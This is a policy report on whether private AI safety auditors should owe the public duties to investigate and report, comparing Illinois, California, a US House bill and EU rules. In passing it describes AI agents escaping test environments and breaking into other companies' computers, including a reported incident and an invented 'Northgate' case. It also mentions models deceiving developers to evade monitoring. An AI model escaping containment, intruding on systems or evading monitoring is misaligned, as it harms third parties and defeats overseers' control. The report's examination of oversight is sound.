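# Statutory public-interest duties for private AI safety auditors

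## Private AI safety auditors and what they owe the public now

A private AI safety auditor is a non-governmental body, for-profit or nonprofit, that checks a frontier developer's safety practices or models and reports its findings. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. People in the field mostly call the auditors "evaluators". The best known, including METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, are small organisations, and several specialise in one kind of danger, such as biological weapons or models that deceive their users.

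For years, AI developers chose whether to let private safety auditors examine them. In 2026, lawmakers began to write rules for these audits. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes three examples: Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028, California has created an official designation for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), and a bill in Congress would require assessments twice a year. Such laws give private firms a role in protecting the public, which raises the question of what those firms owe the public in return.

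In this report, a public-interest duty is a legal obligation that the auditor owes to the public or the state and that the audited company (the auditee) cannot waive by contract. The two most demanding candidates are a duty to look for undisclosed dangers and a duty to report them to the state. Currently, most of an AI auditor's obligations come from its contract with the developer.

### Three different jobs

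The word "audit" covers at least three kinds of work on frontier AI, and a good result in one proves little about the others.

An auditor may test a model by prompting it, attacking its safeguards and recording what it does. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI sorts the claims that such tests can support into three groups: whether a model can plausibly have some capability, how well a safeguard withstands a given attack, and how different models compare under equal conditions. Each claim is about a particular model in a particular set-up.

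A compliance audit instead checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, a written policy that names dangerous capabilities and commits the company to certain steps if a model reaches them. Most large developers have published one. The auditor checks, for example, whether the company ran the tests before release and whether the right person signed off. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call confirming a specific claim or commitment "verification". They found little of it in practice, partly because companies have seldom made claims specific enough to verify.

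A company can follow its own safety framework even when that framework sets the danger threshold so high that nothing ever reaches it. Brundage and colleagues observe that frameworks often do set very high thresholds, and that outsiders have done little work on whether safeguards suffice against a clearly defined threat. They want auditors to measure companies against regulation and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies. Kalkar and colleagues, who are more cautious, would have lawmakers set the criteria. They would not let IVOs decide which risks call for regulatory intervention, because that would invite ideological capture. The two groups disagree about who should decide how safe is safe enough, and it is not obvious that a private firm should.

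Readers of an accurate audit can easily get the wrong impression of a company by taking a sound finding about one part for a finding about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". For example, an auditor might establish that a company's flagship product is well controlled while a riskier internal model with wider permissions goes unexamined. Or the company might relax a filter the week after the test.

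### Access on the developer's terms

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' trade body, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement expertise "where appropriate". On this account, outside assessors complement the company's internal risk assessment, and the company decides when they would help.

Brundage and colleagues surveyed auditing practice as of December 2025 and found that evaluators almost always work under confidential, individually negotiated contracts. Neither regulators nor the public usually see the terms on scope, access and publication. Most evaluators get only "black-box" access, which lets them send the model inputs and read its outputs. They rarely if ever see training data or the model's internal workings. They seldom get more than a few weeks, and often only days, whereas aviation certification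 takes months. They may also face tight limits on the number of queries, or a provider may switch to a weaker model under heavy load without telling anyone. The whole field probably employs a few hundred people full time. Many of the paper's contributors work for evaluation bodies and drew on their own experience where they had no published source, so they are well placed to describe the field but also have a stake in it.

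Little had changed by November 2026, when Kalkar and colleagues wrote that developers still largely decide what is assessed, who assesses it, who pays and what is made public. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to embed outside evaluators in their laboratories, and disputes over publication had begun.

Some engagements go further. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and in one analysis it drew on an unredacted safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. But Anthropic chose to allow this, and it also decides whether to invite METR back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new auditor laws, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them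 to let us back in."

How much an audit can reveal depends heavily on access, and Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for it, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They give their own cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What can still escape it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to versions of one system, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
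| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view of model internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Problems in unsampled systems; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware, facilities at short notice | Evasion methods that no designer foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

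Suppose a company has secretly trained a second, more dangerous model. An AAL-1 team has three weeks and a connection to the first model, and it takes the company's written statement about its training largely at face value. The team could honestly report that it found no evidence of the tested system reliably helping with novel cyberattacks, without taking the secret model into account. At AAL-4, several independently chosen teams would compare tamper-evident records of the company's computing hardware with its declared training, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and arrive unannounced. Staff could earn bounties for disclosing unaccounted-for computing power. These measures should expose the second model even if the executives had tried to hide it.

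AAL-4 does not exist yet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged it infeasible and AAL-3 at least very difficult. They recommended AAL-1 as the floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. So any legal duty that lawmakers impose soon will fall on auditors working near the bottom of the scale, who have to trust much of what the company tells them. The scale also measures only evidence, not obligations, so an auditor with AAL-3 access might learn a great deal about a company and still have promised to tell nobody outside it.

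### Voluntary commitments

The most prominent promise so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from the internal team and the external assessor, and ensures that the company acts on them.

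The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, as the National Law Review explained. It imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. It also does not settle who counts as independent, what qualifications an auditor needs, how the auditor should test or whether anyone must publish the results. The auditor reports to the company's own board, which is the accord's most telling feature on the question of public duty. The signatories acknowledged that codifying the steps in law might make sense over time.

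On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). By early December the administration's AI task force had met the companies and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is firmer than the original page, but the accord gives the government no penalty to apply if a company misses the deadline, and the deadline does not specify what the auditor owes to anyone.

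Evaluators have made promises of their own. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which issued a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for a credible independent evaluation. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise the conditions: at least open-ended freedom to query the model and ideally access to its internals, enough computing power for exploratory tests, enough time, and control over scope, methods and the presentation of results. AEF-1 cannot make a developer grant adequate access, and they point out that it presupposes an evaluator who already has it.

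SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk before release, has published how it applies the standard. It accepts no funding that depends on results, and it discloses any money it takes. If it thinks its access was too limited to judge an aspect of safety, it will say so in its public report. Developers see that report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. These commitments are much stricter than anything in the accord, but they concern the honesty and quality of SecureBio's work, and none of them requires it to report a dangerous finding to a public authority.

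People disagree about whether law would improve on this. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is done to satisfy a legal requirement, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Both can be right, because a law's effect depends largely on which duty it imposes.

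### Four kinds of duty

An auditor plainly breaches the duty not to mislead by signing a report it knows to be false. A stricter version of the duty would also prohibit a report whose statements are all true but which leaves readers believing something false. Much of the duty's practical value comes from this extension.

The duty to do competent work concerns skill and care, which must be judged against a standard, and AI auditing's standards are weak. Brundage and colleagues found that assessors use different threat models and scoring rules, and often don't state the criteria for a pass. A court deciding what a reasonable AI auditor would have done could look to AEF-1, but would find little else to rely on.

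Under a duty to investigate, the auditor must search for problems that the auditee has not disclosed, rather than check what the auditee hands over. This costs money, annoys the client, and requires rights of access to the auditee's systems. O'Shaughnessy's worry about minimal compliance seems strongest for duties that a checklist can satisfy. An open-ended duty to search is harder to satisfy that way, but courts would also find it harder to say when an auditor has done enough.

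The duty to report requires the auditor to tell a public authority about certain findings, whether or not the auditee agrees. This duty conflicts directly with the confidentiality clause.

The parties to a commercial contract can agree to all four. A developer has good reason to ask for honesty and competence, which make the audit worth having, but little reason to ask for the other two. Brundage and colleagues argue that frontier AI auditors should owe their duties centrally to AI users and the broader public as well as to clients, and that full reports should go to regulators "in some cases". These proposals bind an auditor only if a law or a negotiated clause requires them.

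### An invented case

Suppose a developer called Northgate hires an auditor called Calder for four weeks to check whether Northgate followed its safety framework before it released a model. The contract gives Calder the release file, a sample of test logs and six interviews. Calder must deliver its report to a committee of Northgate's board, and only Northgate may publish it. Calder must keep everything else it learns confidential, even after the engagement ends.

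In the second week, a Calder analyst sees that the incident ticket numbers jump from 41 to 44. The test logs stop for two days in the same week. In an interview, an engineer mentions "the time the agent got out", glances at the company lawyer and changes the subject. The file contains no record of any incident. This may be nothing, or an AI agent may have escaped its test environment and entered somebody else's computers, as OpenAI agents under test did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

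Calder's duties depend first on Northgate's framework. If the framework requires a written review of every serious incident before release, Calder's job includes checking the missing tickets. A competent auditor would ask for them and, if Northgate refused, record that it could not confirm compliance. Brundage and colleagues would also have the auditor draw an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditing standards provide. But if the framework has no rule about incidents in internal testing, Calder can finish the agreed checks and truthfully report that Northgate complied. The framework would be at fault in that case, but Northgate did not hire Calder to judge the framework.

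Calder may do more than it is required to do. It may ask about tickets 42 and 43, raise the matter with the board committee, add a paragraph on what it could not see, or decline to sign. It may also resign if the contract allows it. If it had negotiated terms like SecureBio's, it could also publish its own report. Even then, Northgate might argue that an undisclosed incident is confidential business information, and the public would not know about the incident while the two sides argued over redacting it.

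Under this contract, Calder may not open the ticketing system without permission, question a seventh employee or examine the agent itself. It also may not publish its suspicions, warn the company whose computers the agent may have entered, or call a regulator. A statute might override the confidentiality clause in some places, but the contract itself contains no such exception. An auditor that breaks it because of two missing numbers and an awkward silence risks a lawsuit and the loss of its next client.

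Some public-interest duties would change this position more than others. Under the stricter version of a duty not to mislead the public, Calder could not sign a clean opinion for Northgate to show customers while it suspected a concealed escape. A duty to investigate would require Calder to pursue the two tickets even if the framework had no rule on incidents, provided the law also gave it the right to see them. A duty to report would require Calder to tell an authority, but the law would have to specify whether suspicion is enough or Calder must first establish what happened.

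The last two duties, to investigate and to report, depend on each other. An auditor that must report what it knows is better off not reading the tickets, unless it is also required to investigate. If it has to investigate but not report, it will learn exactly what the agent did but tell only Northgate's board, which may well have known already. If Calder resigns, it is still bound by its promise of confidentiality, so the next auditor, hired on the same terms, will start with the release file and have to notice the gap for itself.

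## What AI laws and bills require of auditors

If one of the AI laws passed or bills written by the end of 2026 applied to Northgate, Calder's position would depend on its rules about who appoints and pays the auditor, what the auditor must examine, what access it has, who receives its report, and whom the state can punish for a bad audit. These rules differ widely between the texts from Illinois, California, Congress and the European Union.

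### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law on 6 July 2026, comes closest to the job Calder was doing. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, each developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

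The developer chooses the auditor and pays it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's results. Illinois has no licence or register for auditors. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". This is a duty to do competent work, but it requires little while the field's standards remain so weak.

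The auditor has to state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with all of section 10 of the Act. Most of that section concerns paperwork: the framework, the transparency report that accompanies each new model, and regular summaries to the state government of the risks from models used inside the company. But section 10 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An auditor can't easily confirm that a company told the truth about its risks by reading only what the company wrote about them, so on a broad reading, the auditor has to look for facts that the company left out. But the Act doesn't clearly rule out an audit that only compares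 the published claims with the documents supplied.

The developer's duty to report "critical safety incidents" to the state is in section 15, outside the audit. The auditor will check whether the developer followed its own incident response procedures, because the framework has to cover them, but not whether it reported the incident to the state. The definition of an incident is also narrow, since loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If Northgate's agent broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, Illinois would probably not treat this as a critical safety incident, unless the agent had deceived Northgate to evade monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

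The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. Calder could therefore ask for tickets 42 and 43. Its right to question a seventh employee or run the agent is less clear, because the clause doesn't mention staff or systems. The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on the premises, and impose confidentiality. These restrictions have some justification, because the auditor may be reading about how to steal or misuse a model. But an auditor that leaves without notes will find it hard to prove what it saw if a regulator asks or a court examines the audit.

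The finished report goes to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If these officials ask for the report, they are entitled only to the redacted version. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters evidently thought the state might obtain one, perhaps in an investigation, although they gave it no right to one.

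The Act penalizes only developers, even when an auditor knowingly issues a false report. A developer that fails to commission the audit or breaks its own framework can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. The lead auditor must sign to certify the results, and the Act leaves other laws in force, so a fraudulent signature could have consequences under those laws. Under the Act itself, a careless auditor risks only its reputation, and a developer that wants an audit that reports few problems might still rehire it.

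### California

California has regulated AI auditors but has not required any audits. One of the two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 expressly disclaims any audit requirement, despite the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

From 1 January 2029, the first law bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency (text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack might not count if the company commissioned it for its own purposes.

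To register, an auditor only has to supply its contact details, its certifications, a list of the laws it audits against, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and an operating procedure that names the standards it uses. There is no exam, and the agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The conduct rules are stricter. The auditor must use impartial professional judgement, assemble a team with the necessary skills, and follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". It may not audit its own work or hold interests that would be expected to impair its objectivity, although reasonable pay from the auditee does not count. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the auditee during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also banned them from taking one for a year afterwards.

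The report goes to the auditee, and the law does not require anyone to pass it on. The auditor gets no right of access, but it must describe in the report any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access it had. If the two tickets fell within the scope of the audit, Calder would have to state in the report that it never saw them, but Northgate could keep the report to itself.

An earlier version of AB 1405 prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The enacted text has no such clause. An auditor that lied would presumably still breach the rule on impartial judgement in reporting its findings, and it would have signed a false statement that the audit met the law's requirements. A report that was literally true but misleading would be harder to catch under these requirements.

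Unlike Illinois, California can punish the auditor. A violation is grounds for removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General, after the agency has given the auditor notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. Removal would bar the firm from covered audits in the state where many of the largest developers are based. AB 1405 sets no fine of its own. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The law also protects an auditor's employees who tell the state that their employer is breaking these rules, but it does not protect those who want to reveal a danger at the company being audited.

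The second law, SB 813, adds a voluntary tier above the register, in which an auditor can ask the state to designate it as an IVO. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and choose suitable methods, whether it has the technical staff, and how it manages conflicts of interest. IVOs may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess if the fees don't depend on the results. The agency must consult working groups on its standards, and the groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

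Every year an IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature on its own methods, governance and funding, but it need not report what it found at any developer. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must take account of conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and material misrepresentations in audit reports. The misrepresentation ground is the clearest statement in either California law that an auditor must not mislead, but it applies only to auditors that have volunteered for designation.

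Developers might still commission an audit because it could help them in a lawsuit. If somebody claims that an AI system harmed them, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The claimant can respond that the audit was superficial or that the company ignored it. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* advises companies that an audit can help to reduce their liability. The rule refers to the fact that an audit took place and does not mention its result, so unless courts look closely at what the auditor did, a cheap audit will help a developer nearly as much as a good one.

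Newsom wanted to move faster. His Executive Order N-9-26, issued on 18 September, requires the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The ban on unregistered auditing still starts in 2029. The order also asked for advice on much stronger measures. One was to make frontier developers host an IVO inside their laboratories for regular audits, as TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reported. Another was to have IVOs verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that state law already requires.

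The state responded with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November, which the agency prepared with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts (Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich). Its proposals would make California's optional scheme compulsory. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to have their models independently tested throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). IVOs would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or technical expertise. The state would also consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

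The most important proposal for a duty to report is in California, where licensed IVOs would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. Developers could not decide what to redact before the state sees the findings, as they can in Illinois. The proposal will not be binding unless the Legislature acts. Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

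### The FRONTIER Act bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Its text is dated 22 July 2026, and Kalkar and colleagues still described it as a bill in November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

The bill contains two audits. The lighter one applies to frontier developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. It closely follows Illinois in having a third party, who is chosen by the developer and needs no licence, check every year whether the developer has followed its own framework. The bill improves on Illinois by giving the auditor access to personnel and systems as well as documents, and by requiring a developer that publishes a redacted report to send the unredacted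 version to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

The heavier audit applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. They must retain a federally licensed IVO to judge whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The IVO therefore can't pass a company just for following a weak framework, as Calder could. The bill defines adequacy as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This asks a great deal of a private firm, which must weigh a model's benefits to science or business against a small chance of mass death. The IVO makes the first judgement, subject to any minimum requirements the Under Secretary sets. Kalkar and colleagues wanted lawmakers to make such choices themselves.

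The developer still selects the IVO, and presumably pays it. The bill bans result-based pay for the lighter audit, but it leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary must write within 180 days. Before licensing an IVO, the Under Secretary must find that it is independent of the AI industry and that its assessment plan is adequate. The developers' obligation begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with capacity to take on the work, so it never begins if no suitable organisation applies.

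An IVO would have "timely access upon request" to the unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems it reasonably needs, but no right to enter at any time. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment "at any time" if she or he thinks it necessary, for instance to check an earlier finding or after a serious incident. The bill doesn't require a different IVO to check the earlier finding. Developers may impose confidentiality and security rules on IVOs only if these are reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report.

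The IVO must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and the developer cannot edit it first. The report must include every failure or material weakness the IVO has identified, and a senior member of the IVO must certify that it omits no material information. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO has seven more days to state whether that is enough. If the IVO concludes between regular reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must inform both parties within seven days. The public gets a redacted version, and the Under Secretary can review redactions that officials think excessive.

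If an IVO determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development or use, initially for up to 45 days in most cases. An IVO may report ordinary violations to the Attorney General but does not have to. I suspect the routine reports would matter more than the emergency referral, because the IVO has to send them whether or not it thinks disaster is close. The 72 hours start only when the IVO makes its determination, so a nervous IVO can delay the referral by putting off the determination.

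Suppose Northgate is large enough for the heavier audit and Calder has a licence. Calder could now demand the tickets, interview the engineer again without relying on Northgate's goodwill, and examine the agent. The federal definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt, so Northgate itself would have to report an escape within 72 hours of learning facts that gave it a reasonable belief one had occurred. Calder would include any weaknesses it found behind the escape in its next report to the government. But the bill does not require Calder to notice that the ticket numbers jump from 41 to 44.

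#### What happens to a bad IVO

An IVO must not knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission. This duty is broader than California's because it covers omissions. The bill's fines for breaches of the IVO provisions, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply only to developers. The main sanction for an IVO is losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence on finding, among other things, that the IVO has broken its obligations, departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work, or lost its independence. Lying to the government could also be a crime under the general federal law on false statements, which the bill does not displace.

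Under the strictest ground for revocation, an IVO loses its licence if models it has verified turn out not to have had acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. On the bill's wording, this exception would not cover an IVO that missed a hidden danger, however careful it had been. IVOs therefore have a strong reason to search for dangers, even though the bill never orders them to. How strong depends on how often anybody checks their work, since most weak safeguards don't lead to a catastrophe that reveals them.

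The same bill largely protects IVOs from lawsuits. If a catastrophic risk materialises in a model that a licensed IVO has assessed, victims can sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. They cannot recover property losses from it. An IVO that acted consistently with its statutory obligations and the Under Secretary's rules has, by definition, not committed wilful misconduct. There is a case for some protection, because very few organisations of this size could insure against a billion-dollar disaster, and the good ones might decline the work. But the bill removes liability for negligence, even gross negligence, so only the licensing authority can enforce the duty to do competent work.

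#### The effect on state laws

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in several areas, including third-party auditing. It would probably block Illinois's audit requirement, because developers must commission the audit, although the state might argue that a law already enacted is not "new". California's current laws have a better chance of surviving because they regulate auditors and require nothing of developers. The bill would block most of the November proposals, because they would make developers submit to testing. Congress could thus replace a weak state audit with a stronger federal one for the largest companies, while preventing California from requiring anything stronger.

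The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the market for IVOs. The reports must cover how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones from entering the market, and how independent they are from the AI industry.

### The European Union

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose AI models on its behalf. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may evaluate a model if a company's documents don't settle whether it has complied with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses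 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Experts appointed under Article 92 of the EU AI Act work for the Commission, so they don't betray a client by reporting their findings to it. Their mandate can also include looking for risks that nobody has disclosed. But the Commission doesn't have to use its power under Article 92, and the Act doesn't require it to evaluate any model regularly. The Act also sets no fine for experts who do the job badly, so the terms of their appointment would have to deal with that.

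The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories commit to appointing qualified independent external evaluators to test models with systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. They also commit to sending the AI Office any available reports from these evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations permit. The evaluators do not sign the code and have no duties under it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

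Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act is a closer parallel to a compulsory private AI audit. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The platform must identify systemic risks diligently, and the auditor judges whether it has met this and its other legal obligations. The platform must give the auditor access to its premises and all relevant data, answer the auditor's questions, and not try to influence the result.

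The platform receives the report and, unlike an Illinois developer, must send the complete version to the Commission and the national regulator. It may remove confidential information only from the version it publishes. The auditor must be independent and competent, and may not charge fees that depend on the audit's result. Article 37 sets no penalty for an auditor that breaks these rules, and it does not instruct the auditor to contact the regulator directly.

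### Who must tell the state, and who must search

Only the FRONTIER bill requires private auditors hired by developers to report findings about the developer to the state. IVOs in California report to the state only about themselves. In Illinois and under the Digital Services Act, the auditee passes the report to the authorities, an arrangement that is weaker in Illinois because of the redactions. Experts under Article 92 report to a public authority, but only because it appointed them. California would also require auditors to report findings about developers to the state if it adopted the November proposal on unredacted findings.

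No law or bill explicitly requires a developer-hired auditor to look for what the developer has not disclosed. Article 92 of the EU AI Act comes closest to an explicit mandate to investigate, but the Commission can decline to use it. Elsewhere the pressure to search is indirect. An auditor in Illinois has to confirm that the developer has not misled the public, and an independent verification organization (IVO) under the FRONTIER bill would lose its licence if it missed a serious danger. A conscientious auditor might treat either as a reason to look for undisclosed records. A court would have difficulty finding that an auditor who didn't look for them had broken the law, particularly in Illinois, where the auditor faces no penalty anyway.

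Duties to be honest and competent are more common, as one would expect, since developers themselves want these qualities in an audit. But the laws already in force impose light penalties on auditors or none at all. The only bill with a full duty to report also gives auditors the broadest protection from lawsuits by the public.

| Text | Who appoints and pays | What the auditor examines | Access | Who receives the report | Sanction on the auditor | Duties on the auditor |
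|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Compliance with section 10, including the developer's framework and public statements | Necessary materials; developer may restrict notes and copying | Developer, which sends the state a redacted copy | None in the Act | Competent work |
| California AB 1405 | Normally the auditee; no audit required | Controls needed to comply with state law | No right of access; auditor records the gaps | Auditee | Removal from register; referral to Attorney General | Competent work; honesty by implication |
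| California SB 813 | Normally the auditee; state designates IVOs | Not fixed | No right of access | No rule for audit findings; IVO reports on itself to the state | Suspension or loss of designation | Honesty and competent work, for designated IVOs |
| FRONTIER bill, yearly audit | Developer | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Necessary materials, staff and systems | Developer, which sends an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary | None specific to the auditor | Competent work |
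| FRONTIER bill, IVO assessment | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Whether safeguards against catastrophic risk are adequate | Unredacted materials, staff and systems on request | Under Secretary and developer simultaneously | Loss of licence; lawsuits only for wilful misconduct causing death or serious injury | Honesty, competent work and reporting; indirect pressure to investigate |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Commission | Compliance or systemic risks | The model, including source code | Commission | No fine in the Act | Investigation and reporting, as the appointment requires |
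| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Systemic risks of the model | As the developer's commitments provide | Developer, which passes available reports to the AI Office | None | None; the code binds the developer |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platform | Compliance with the platform's legal obligations | All relevant data and premises | Platform, which sends the full report to regulators | None in Article 37 | Competent and objective work |

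## How the law can bind a private auditor to the public

A duty to the public does little unless somebody can enforce it against the auditor. Lawmakers can write the duty into a statute and let officials fine or prosecute an auditor that breaks it. They can also make it a condition of a licence, so that an auditor that breaks it loses the right to work. Courts can make the auditor pay damages to people harmed by a bad audit. Financial auditors in the United States face all three, and judges have spent about a century deciding the limits of each.

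### The public watchdog

The best-known American statement of an auditor's public role comes from a dispute over tax papers. In 1975 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was checking the oil company Amerada Hess and found $7,830 of questionable payments from a "special disbursement account". It opened a criminal investigation and ordered the company's auditor, Arthur Young & Co., to hand over its files, including notes on which of Amerada's tax positions might fail and what that would cost. Amerada told Arthur Young to refuse. An appeals court protected the notes, reasoning that companies would stop being candid with auditors if the IRS could read the auditors' notes.

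In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to give an independent auditor's tax accrual workpapers the protection from disclosure that a lawyer's notes receive. The Court reasoned that a lawyer's job is to present the client's case in the best light, while an independent auditor serves as a "public watchdog". The auditor takes on "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client" and owes "ultimate allegiance" to creditors, shareholders and the investing public.

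The Court's ruling was much narrower than its language. It held that the notes were relevant to the tax investigation and that judges should not create an immunity Congress had not provided. It did not decide that investors could sue a careless auditor, or that an auditor must volunteer anything to the state. The IRS won because a statute already gave it the power to summon the papers. An AI auditor could have the same watchdog role without any official having the power to demand its notes. In Illinois, the auditor might have few notes, since the developer may restrict note-taking.

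The Court also answered the worry that managers would be less candid with auditors. An auditor cannot simply accept the company's word, and if managers withhold information, the auditor must qualify its opinion or decline to give one. Responsible managers would not risk that, because investors would take it as a warning. This argument works only if readers know what a qualified opinion means and react to it. AI auditing has no settled form of opinion yet, and it is hard to say who would punish Northgate if Calder reported that it never saw tickets 42 and 43.

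### A duty in a statute

The statute determines who can enforce the duty it creates, usually a prosecutor, an attorney general or an agency. An auditor that breaches the duty risks a financial penalty or, if the breach is a crime, a criminal record. Britain's Companies Act 2006, for example, makes it an offence, punishable by a fine, for an auditor to knowingly or recklessly include a materially misleading statement in its report on a company's accounts.

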